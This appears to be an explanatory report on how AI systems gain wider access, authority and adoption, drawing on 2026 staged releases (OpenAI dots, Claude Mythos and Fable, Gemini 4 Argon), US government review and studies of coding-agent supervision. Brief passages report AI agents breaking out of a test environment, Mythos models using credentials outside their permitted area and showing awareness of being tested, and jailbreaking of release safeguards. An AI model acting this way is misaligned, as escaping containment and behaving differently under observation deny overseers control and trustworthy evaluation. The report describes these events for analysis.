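# How AI systems move from limited, supervised use to a central place in the economy

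## What widens when an AI system's role expands

The developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually starts by admitting a few users, giving the system narrow permissions and having people check most of what it does. Some systems stay at that point or disappear. Others reach many more people, act with less checking and become part of how firms and households work, until doing without them would be expensive. This expansion consists of several changes that often happen together, but each has its own causes and can stop or reverse while the others continue.

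Much of the current expansion in AI's role involves agents, which are AI systems with tools that let them run code, call other services, change files or buy things. A plain chatbot only returns text, and its reader must do any acting. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous, which departs from the historical sense of the term.

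### OpenAI's dots

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced agents called "dots". OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe them as always-on agents that make progress on ongoing work between conversations. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and works through the apps its user connects. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* repeats an example from the launch in which a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. The tester's dot prepared the invoice and sent it after the tester approved.

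At first OpenAI offered dots to adults on two of its more expensive plans, Pro and Business Premium. Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait, and large organisations on the Enterprise plan could try a beta that was off by default. On 19 November, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026), the company added all Business Standard users and a small number of subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. The largest step came on 2 December, when OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that it was extending dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and to the European countries left out in September. It also switched dots on by default for Enterprise customers, who pay nothing for them until 14 January 2027. Users must still approve every purchase.

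OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that dots started with a limited rollout because they need a great deal of computing power and because it would help both the company and its users learn how people actually use them. OpenAI's reasons for widening access match these two. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that the company credited gains in efficiency. It had begun to route some tasks to models that need less computing than GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the first dots, and it put the cost of one newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, at about one-seventh of Astra's on harder everyday tasks. The company also said that Pro users, whom it regards as eager early adopters, had helped it make dots more reliable. The delay in Europe came instead from the time regulatory approvals took.

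These are the company's own explanations, and it also had commercial motives, since dots compete with Meta's Muse assistant, but the explanations fit the order of events. They also show that a system may start small for reasons that have little to do with danger. Developers call opening access in conditional steps "staged release", and the condition can be capacity or official permission instead of evidence of safety.

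### Access, authority, supervision, adoption and dependence

The clearest change in the role of dots between September and December was in access, meaning who may use a system. Access expanded from a few vetted partners to anyone.

Authority means what a system is permitted to do without asking, such as editing files, sending messages or spending money. A dot's authority changed much less. Since the launch, OpenAI has added ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature through which a dot can complete a purchase for a subscriber in the United States. The user must approve each purchase, so the dot gained a tool but no authority to spend. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* makes the same distinction in its advice to users: a $100 budget for a coffee maker limits the price but does not give permission to buy. A dot also has no authority over password changes,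 which always stay with the user, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Unveils Always-On 'Dots' Agents, Cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol Model At DevDay 2026* (2026).

In practice, an AI agent's authority depends largely on its settings. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists several options for a connected app, including one that makes ChatGPT ask before it reads anything and one that lets it read freely. When Grok Bot, a competing agent from xAI, requests approval, the user can choose "Allow once" or "Always allow". xAI's *Use Grok Bot* explains that "Always allow" saves a standing rule. Someone other than the user may also choose an agent's settings. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, which covers agents that employees build for their workplace, actions that change data require human approval by default, but the agent's author can configure this.

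Supervision is how people check a system's actions, whether before each action, during the work, afterwards, or by sample. It overlaps with authority, because a system that must ask before an action lacks the authority to take it on its own. Yet two systems with identical authority can get very different supervision if one user reads the activity log every evening and another never opens it. Supervision changes in form as well as amount. In December OpenAI said that dots had become less likely to ask for permission that the user had already given, and in the same release it added a view of work in progress and recent results. This meant fewer checks before an action and more opportunity to check during and after it, though a feature list cannot show whether users take that opportunity.

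Software can also take over part of the checking. OpenAI's *Permission modes* describes three settings for ChatGPT on a user's computer. Under the default, it works inside one workspace and asks the user when it needs to go further. Under "Auto-review", an automatic reviewer handles those requests, though OpenAI warns that it can make mistakes. Under "Full access", ChatGPT can edit any file and run commands over the network without approval, which OpenAI says significantly raises the risk of data loss and leaks. Grok Bot resembles the middle setting in that it automatically checks each action, runs most of them, and shows the user only the rest. A person who switches from the default to "Full access" has the same product and subscription, so access is unchanged, but ChatGPT has much more authority and much less supervision.

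Adoption is the share of people, firms or tasks that use a system at all. Access makes adoption possible but does not guarantee it. When OpenAI switched dots on by default for Enterprise customers, employees gained access without anyone at their firm having to choose it, but an employee who never opens the feature has not adopted it. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026), ChatGPT as a whole has 1.2 billion weekly users but more than 100 million paying subscribers, or roughly one subscriber for every twelve users. Some subscribers pay for the Go plan, which does not include dots. Neither figure measures how many people have set up a dot or rely on one.

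That last condition is dependence, or how hard it would be to do without a system, given the money and time required and the skills lost through using it. Dots have features that could produce dependence. They learn a user's preferences over time and take on continuing responsibilities, and OpenAI writes that small business owners already use them to run day-to-day operations. But OpenAI is selling the product to these owners, and two months is a short time for them to lose the ability to do tasks such as invoicing themselves. Ortiz, who was won over by the product, sees the free Enterprise period as an attempt to get firms "hooked". That fairly describes the incentive, but it is not evidence that firms have become dependent.

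The five do not always increase together. A chatbot with a billion users may have no authority if it only answers questions. A bank might let an agent with only a handful of users pay suppliers and move money between accounts overnight, which is more authority than most consumer products have. OpenAI's pilot of "specialist dots" for procurement and invoice processing is a step towards roles of this kind, although permission to process an invoice need not include permission to pay it. Dependence can also vary separately from authority. A translation agency whose staff draft everything with a chatbot, and can no longer work at their old speed without it, depends heavily on a system that cannot send an email. A hobbyist may give an agent full control of a spare computer and delete the agent the next day without disruption.

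An AI system is embedded when it is widely adopted, people have arranged their work around it, and they depend on it heavily. A system can be embedded without having much authority, so many accounts of expansion are mistaken in using growing autonomy to measure a growing role.

### Scales of automation and autonomy

The habit of measuring by autonomy has a long history in the study of how people work with machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a firm's own agents by risk, traces it to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens took up the scale in 2000, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. In their version it runs roughly as follows:

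1. The computer offers no help, and the human decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the human approves.
6. It allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and then informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it selects to do so.
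10. It decides and acts without regard to the human.

A dot's purchase is at level 5. A command that ChatGPT runs under "Full access" is at level 7 or above, depending on what the user can see.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also saw that a single level of automation could not describe a whole system. They divided a task into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action) and allowed each its own level. A dot doing background research, for example, searches connected apps unprompted, but its tools can only read, so it cannot send a message or change anything. Automation is therefore high for acquiring and analysing information and absent for action, and an average of the two levels would not accurately describe either.

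*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who directs everything the agent does. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who plans and carries out the work with the agent and can edit the agent's work or take over at any point. At level 3 the user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences while it leads the work. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent involves only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs consent, possibly under conditions the user set beforehand. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can only monitor activity logs and use an emergency off switch. Dots seem closest to level 4. For that level, Feng and colleagues raise the open design question of how to keep users from disengaging and giving "meaningless approvals".

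Scales of this sort are not interchangeable because they define their levels differently. The levels that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents*, use "consultant" for an AI that contributes only when a human invokes it, while Feng and colleagues use the word for the human when the agent is in charge. The top levels also differ, which largely explains why sources disagree about whether fully autonomous agents are already in operation. *Defining AI Agents* reports, from a 2025 source, that they are not, and it includes a scale on which full autonomy means performing all tasks without oversight or control. Feng and colleagues place existing research systems, including The AI Scientist, at level 5 because that level requires only that the user's part shrink to watching the agent and being able to switch it off.

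Morris and colleagues suggest that higher autonomy comes with more capable AI. But under the permission settings described above, one product can run with three degrees of authority on the same afternoon. Both points can hold if capability limits how much authority a system can handle well, while people choose how much it gets. Greater capability would then allow people to give a system more authority, but would not cause them to do so.

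These scales describe well how work is divided between a system and the person using it. That covers authority and a good part of supervision, which is what the designer of a control room or an approval screen needs. The scales leave out how many people use such systems and what would happen if the systems were gone. An observer-level agent in one laboratory ranks above a collaborator-level agent in every hospital of a country, though losing the hospital agent would matter far more. *ARC* holds that higher levels of autonomy call for more rigorous controls. That is reasonable for a firm comparing its own agents, but a public authority that went by the level alone would overlook how much the hospitals depend on their agent.

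This literature mentions dependence in passing, as a hazard. *Defining AI Agents* warns of over-reliance among people who use agents at level 1, near the bottom of the scale. If that is right, dependence can begin well before a system has much authority.

### Movement in both directions

An AI system also need not move up a numbered scale, even though the numbering suggests that it will. OpenAI, for example, was widening access to one product, dots, in the same weeks in which it withheld another, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day before the first test of dots on the Plus plan, the company stated that it had paused internal training and was holding back Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

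Users can also narrow an agent's authority. Dots start with built-in rules about when to act and when to ask, and users can add stricter ones. Tom's Guide recommends a rule that lets the dot draft emails but not send them until the user has approved the exact wording and the recipients. When a new Plus subscriber follows that advice, the number of people with access grows while the agent's authority stays narrow.

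Some of the five are easier to reverse than others. A developer can withdraw access to a model it hosts, and a user can cut an agent's authority by changing a setting. Dependence falls more slowly, because people first have to recover skills or find a substitute. Past adoption can also make leaving too costly even when a better option exists, which economists call lock-in.

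## How developers and governments open access in stages

A developer controls access more directly than it controls adoption or dependence, at least while it runs the model on its own servers. A full staged release has five steps.

| Step | Who can use the model | What usually permits the next step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Tests of dangerous capabilities and of whether the model keeps to its instructions | The developer |
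| Vetted partners | Selected organisations, often security teams | Safeguards that hold up against attempts to bypass them | The developer, in 2026 sometimes with the US government |
| Paying users with safeguards | Subscribers, firms and software developers | Enough computing power and a tolerable level of misuse | The developer |
| General access | Anyone, including people who pay nothing | A judgement that the model would do little harm even without its safeguards | The developer |
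| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model's trained parameters | No further step | No one |

Few models go through all five steps. Through the fourth, the developer can still close an account, tighten a filter or take the model offline. It loses these powers at the fifth step, when it publishes the weights, because anyone can then run and alter a private copy. When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, it presented this as an attraction, arguing in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) that governments whose data cannot leave the country could run such models themselves. Publishing the weights also requires stronger evidence than the earlier steps, because the developer has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards.

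Internal use carries risks for outsiders too. According to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment in the summer of 2026 and got into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. One of the models behind those agents was unreleased. In August, OpenAI paused work on GPT-6 Astra before any customer had it, because it could not rule out that the model could write working attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers.

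### From GPT-2 to structured access

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue text for several paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce disinformation and spam, so it published the model in four sizes: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Between releases it looked for misuse and worked with outside researchers on ways to detect machine-written text. By November it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Many critics thought the original decision overcautious, according to Digital Citizen's *What Is Anthropic's Claude Mythos*.

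The lack of misuse of a smaller model was weak evidence that a larger one would be safe to release, because the smaller model may have been too poor to be worth misusing. OpenAI also could not reverse a release, because each one made the model's weights public. It did not fully control the timing either, since two Brown University graduates published their own replication of the largest model in August, three months before OpenAI released the original.

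OpenAI changed its method with GPT-3 in June 2020, keeping the weights private and letting customers' software send requests to the model on OpenAI's servers. This allowed the company to monitor how people used the model and cut off those who broke its rules. Applicants joined a waiting list and described what they wanted to build. OpenAI dropped the list in November 2021, citing progress with its safeguards.

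Toby Shevlane named and defended the approach in *Structured Access* (2022). He argued that developers should use technical and bureaucratic means to control how people interact with a system, so that they can use its safe capabilities but cannot use its dangerous ones or reverse-engineer the model. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, described a range of options from fully closed through gradual, hosted, cloud-based and downloadable release to fully open. Closed systems leave power with a few companies and are hard for outsiders to study, while open ones are hard to control once released. Her gradient describes how open a system is at a given moment, and a developer can stop anywhere along it.

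### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, a report on its tests, that it had decided against general release because of the large increase in capabilities. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a group of security teams and makers of critical software so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had tools of similar strength. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) puts the initial number of partners at about 50. The programmer Simon Willison, who was not a partner, thought the risks were credible and that restricting access was a reasonable trade-off for giving defenders a head start.

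Anthropic said from the outset that it would widen access only once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards first on a weaker Opus model, where a failure would do less harm.

On 9 June Anthropic judged that it had met the condition and launched one model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, to the Glasswing partners. Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable. When they detect one about hacking, most areas of biology and chemistry, or copying the model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to err on the side of blocking and expected them to be triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

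Anthropic's evidence for release came largely from attempts to "jailbreak" the model, or get around its safeguards. Participants in an external bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic aimed to make the remaining jailbreaks take enough time and resources that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale, and did not claim that the safeguards were unbreakable. To help with this, it began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days.

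The launch also had a second set of stages, unrelated to hacking. Customers who paid by usage got full access to Fable 5 immediately. Subscribers were to have it at no extra cost until 22 June, then pay for it separately until Anthropic had enough computing power to include it in subscriptions again. This plan was interrupted when Anthropic took both models offline for some weeks after a US export-control order of 12 June.

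Since then, Anthropic has loosened Fable's safeguards and given more organisations access to Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust, which would mean that many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

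Anthropic expanded access to Mythos through applications. According to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic extended access to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries in June. By November it was admitting organisations through a Cyber Verification Program, whose tiers determine how each may use the model for security work. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that verified US public-sector security teams can now use Mythos 5.2 in a government section of Amazon's cloud.

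Firms without verification can also get limited access. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that it had put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws. Large corporate customers can use the newer Mythos 5.2 the same way. These customers can use the model to scan code but can't direct it freely.

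### The June 2026 executive order

Mythos also brought the US government into the process. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, a week before the Fable launch. Under the order, agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model it is building will qualify. If the model will, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release "to other trusted partners", and may choose those partners with officials. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement.

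As the order is worded, the 30-day review comes before even vetted partners get the model, though press accounts often describe it as a review before public release. A developer that also wants a partner stage therefore has to allow time for both before its public launch.

How much delay this causes depends on what the developer would be doing anyway. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that a draft in May allowed 90 days and some in the industry wanted 14. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser, welcomed the cut to 30. In posts quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), he argued that companies could run the review alongside their other preparations and lose no time. He also expected it to cover only models with a marked jump in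 cyber skill, not minor updates. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, considers the customer's position and treats the window as another possible delay to a model the business relies on.

Agencies had 60 days to work out the details. An official said they had finished by 3 August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the administration did not publish the framework. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the administration would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). A coalition of groups from left and right asked for its publication. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent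 advantage*, pointed out that the large companies had read it while open-source developers had mostly been left out. Some secrecy about the benchmark is defensible, because a developer could use a published test of hacking skill to train a model to score below the threshold, but that reason does not apply to the rules on who takes part and how long each step lasts.

The administration later added a separate, looser arrangement, a one-page accord that six companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises it as a voluntary promise of internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*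 (2026). If the auditors publish their findings, outsiders will have evidence about these systems that does not come from the developers.

### GPT-5.6 and the dispute over government-chosen partners

The government influenced a release before its framework existed. On 26 June OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, to only about 20 customers. It had shown the model to officials, who asked for a limited start. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by The National that it had "shared" the customers' participation with the government. But the administration approved the customers, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* in the Los Angeles Times.

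OpenAI complied, but said in the same announcement that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. NDTV Profit reports that the company objected because the process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including security defenders. OpenAI said Sol was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross the company's risk threshold. But it also gave its own reasons for a phased release, saying that the model was a large step up and that nobody could foresee what it might do in combination with other tools. It objected mainly to who chose the partners and for how long.

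Officials imposed the restrictions partly because they feared that criminals would use a model with Mythos's skills to attack critical computer networks. A Reuters report in Cyprus Mail also cites concern that foreign militaries and intelligence services would misuse such models. Asked whether the restrictions undercut American efforts to build AI alliances, the State Department replied that technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". The June order was also meant to give the operators of hospitals, banks and utilities early access to strong models. Anthropic had already kept Mythos Preview from the public on similar grounds, so the government was not the first to act on the general worry.

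The evidence for particular decisions was much harder to assess. Security experts most sharply criticized the action against Fable 5 earlier that month. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. He found no risk in it that other public models, including Chinese ones, did not already pose, and he said almost nobody in his field saw a factual basis for the move. At least 100 executives, security experts and academics wrote to the administration to express concern. Stamos considered whether the release added to the danger from models people can already use, which is a good test for any step of a staged release. His finding about Fable does not settle how the government should have treated Sol, a different model from a different company.

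Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised another objection, warning that a government that helps pick partners could use the choice against companies it is in conflict with. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports his warning alongside one such conflict, in which the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and Anthropic had sued.

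OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July. Axios reported that the administration had approved the launch after more tests and meetings. No law required that approval, and the June order disclaims any such requirement. But the government had just used export controls to get a competitor's models taken offline, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as more than optional. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed whether the process was truly voluntary as an open question.

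### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

By September the partner stage had become short. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September for organisations in Daybreak, its programme for vetted security professionals. It promised the model to paying ChatGPT users and software developers within days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. By the end of the month Astra was running the first dots. OpenAI had placed the model at the "critical" level of its own scale for cyber risk, but it was able to move fast because the public version refuses advanced hacking requests and the company judged that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm far enough.

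OpenAI has since moved the strongest cyber functions into a separate model. *GPT‑6 Cyber*, dated 5 November, introduces a model trained to find exploitable flaws and stay within the scope researchers set. The model went first to a few customers in Daybreak Red, the tier for specialists who test systems by attacking them. A second tier, Daybreak Blue, gives defenders OpenAI's general models for work such as code review. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's claim that the new model beats Astra on most cyber tasks, even those Astra does not refuse. Users of GPT-6 Cyber face stricter identity checks and closer monitoring.

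Google followed a similar course with Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September it gave the model to selected security partners through Fairwind, a programme that vets organisations and admits only approved teams. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reported that Google had said paying developers and its top subscribers would be next, but had set no date. Those groups got access two weeks later. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that the October release covered paying developers, businesses and two subscription plans, but not people who use Gemini for free. At the same time, Google announced that it would admit hundreds more organisations to Fairwind, whose members get a version with specialised cyber capabilities, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*.

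Anthropic released the first public version of its Mythos-class models nine weeks after the first partners got access. For Argon, the gap was about two weeks. None of the three companies has announced an end to its restriction on hacking functions. Developers still release models in stages, but they increasingly also offer separate versions to the public and to verified specialists for as long as a model is on sale.

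### What a partner stage can and cannot reveal

The partners in these programmes do not represent the public well. They are expert security teams working on code they know, and they have every reason to report problems to the developer. Booz Allen, a consultancy in Anthropic's pilot, reported that one analyst using Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team months. Some of the pilot's participants together counted at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic has not published how severe the flaws were or how many have been fixed. Even if the figures are accurate, they reflect what skilled, well-meaning users can achieve and are little guide to what a careless user or a criminal would do with the same model.

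A trial with partners can miss rare failures that become frequent after launch. Suppose a model fails badly once in 100,000 sessions. Partners who run 10,000 sessions between them have about a 90% chance of never seeing the failure, but a public service with ten million sessions a day would produce about 100 such failures daily. This is one reason some developers argue that they can learn certain things only by deploying.

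Deliberate attacks on the safeguards, such as those in Anthropic's bug bounty, make up for part of this. But Anthropic believes the government acted against Fable 5 three days after launch because the government had found a way to jailbreak the model. The severity of that jailbreak is still disputed, but it suggests that narrower jailbreaks remained possible after 1,000 hours of testing had found no universal one.

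Laboratory tests have another growing weakness, which is that a model's output may show suspicion that it is being tested. In more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its permitted area in 3.1% of cases, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also showed this suspicion in their output more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict.

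### How long a restriction matters

Restricting a hosted model achieves less if people can download a similar one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If that held for hacking skill, attackers could have had something close to the April version of Mythos, with no safeguards, by about August. The estimate describes general capability, though, and the gap in hacking may be wider or narrower. Copying could also narrow the gap. Anthropic says that others train models on Claude's outputs at industrial scale, which can reproduce Claude's capabilities without its safeguards.

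The restricted models improve in the meantime. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in its searches for flaws. As long as the developers keep up this pace, verified defenders can stay some months ahead of anyone relying on open weights. This lead only helps if the flaws they find are repaired, since attackers can still use any that are not. People who know a system still have to confirm each flaw and approve the fix, and Anthropic expects confirmation to become the bottleneck.

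Defenders outside the programmes do not get this lead. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse equipped than attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Glasswing at first had no Indian members, and Nasscom, India's software industry association, reportedly wrote to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide. Admitting such firms late reduces the chance that a partner will misuse the model, but it leaves their code unchecked during the months when checking would help most.

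## How supervision changes as users gain experience

Developers decide who may use an agent, but its users mostly decide how closely to check it. Researchers have mostly measured this among programmers, who took up agents early. A coding agent reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands.

*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes the supervision of coding agents as a loop. The developer plans the task, monitors the agent and reviews its output. If something is wrong, the developer either gives the agent new instructions or fixes it by hand, then reviews again. Some developers also add what they have learned to standing instructions for later tasks. Approving single actions is a small part of this work, although companies find it the easiest part to count.

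### Anthropic's study of February 2026

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from interactive sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls on its public API, which other firms use to build Claude models into their own products. A tool call is one action, such as running a command or sending a message. Anthropic can follow the Claude Code sessions from start to finish. The API sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot reliably group their calls into sessions, so it had to judge each action by itself.

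Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, stopping the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.) Anthropic's explanation for both trends is that new users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong.

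The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* described the same result by saying that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers. If a session has four turns, each equally likely to be interrupted, the chance of at least one interruption rises from about 19% to 31% with experience. That is a large relative increase, but about seven in ten of the experienced users' sessions would still have no interruptions.

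It is also uncertain how much of the change comes from experience. The curves cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Anthropic also cautions that the default settings at the time pushed newcomers towards approving each action, and that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more of their input.

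The API data showed a similar pattern. Some human involvement was visible in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Across the whole sample, 73% of calls seemed to have a person involved and 80% seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, for example emailing a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

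Claude assigned these labels because privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the data directly. In a manual check, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person when none was involved. Anthropic therefore treats the involvement figures as upper bounds. However, a customer's staff may review an agent's output later, where Anthropic cannot see them. The sample mixes real work with tests, and several of the riskiest groups of actions look like security exercises. The whole sample comes from one provider, and software engineering makes up nearly half of the calls.

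Agents start some of the supervision themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. However, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which studied almost 18,000 sessions that developers of public software projects chose to share, found that agents rarely stop to ask, even though most of those sessions also came from Claude Code.

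### Longer turns and the deployment overhang

The median turn in Claude Code stayed at around 45 seconds throughout the period Anthropic studied. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests it fell because a doubling of the user base brought in different kinds of work, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at their jobs.

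The length of time people let the agent run rose smoothly, even though Anthropic released new models during that period. If capability alone determined it, each release should have produced a jump. The company concluded that existing models could handle more autonomy than users gave them, and called the gap a "deployment overhang". It found support in its own employees' use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

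Anthropic also compared its figures with an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic acknowledges that this comparison is much weaker. METR's figure measures how long a task would take a person, and a model might finish a five-hour task in 40 minutes. A 50% success rate is also poor for unsupervised work. Users have good reason to keep checking a model that fails half the tasks of that length, so part of the supposed overhang may be justified caution.

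The gap has probably not closed since. Baumann and colleagues, whose data run to September 2026, report that the 99.9th-percentile turn lasts almost an hour and cite a newer capability estimate of 12 hours. The capability estimate more than doubled while the longest turns grew by about a third, though the two sets of turns come from different groups of users. The size of the overhang remains unknown because nobody has yet measured how much further people could extend a model's autonomy before the added failures outweighed the time saved.

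### How the product affects delegation

The June 2026 report in Anthropic's Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, measured delegation with a classifier that rated each conversation from 1 to 5 by how much Claude decided on its own. Sessions in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in the ordinary chat interface and in Cowork, an agent for office work. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated the same kinds of task more fully in Claude Code, and the rest came from a different mix of tasks.

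Working methods can differ greatly, even for the same kind of output. When people produced a blog post or article in chat or Cowork, the median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code contained a single human prompt.

Anthropic concluded that the product probably matters more than the model. Opus, its stronger line of models, served 54% of the Claude Code sessions and only 10% of the others, but among sessions that ran on the cheaper Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. The comparison shows that the same model gets different amounts of latitude in different settings. It cannot separate the effect of the software's design from users' preferences, because people who want to hand over a whole task may choose Claude Code for that reason.

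A company can change default settings overnight. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans no longer ask the user before each action unless the user has chosen otherwise, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In October the company announced the same change for most of its other apps. Even before the change, users were moving this way. By June, 62% had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. The new default makes the February curve hard to repeat, because a newcomer who approves nothing by hand may simply have left the settings alone.

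### When review pays

People who check less may be making a reasonable decision. Reviewing an action costs time, and it helps only if the action is wrong, the reviewer notices and the error would have been costly. Let *p* be the probability of an error, *c* the chance that a reviewer catches it, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *R* the cost of the review. Review then pays when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *R*.

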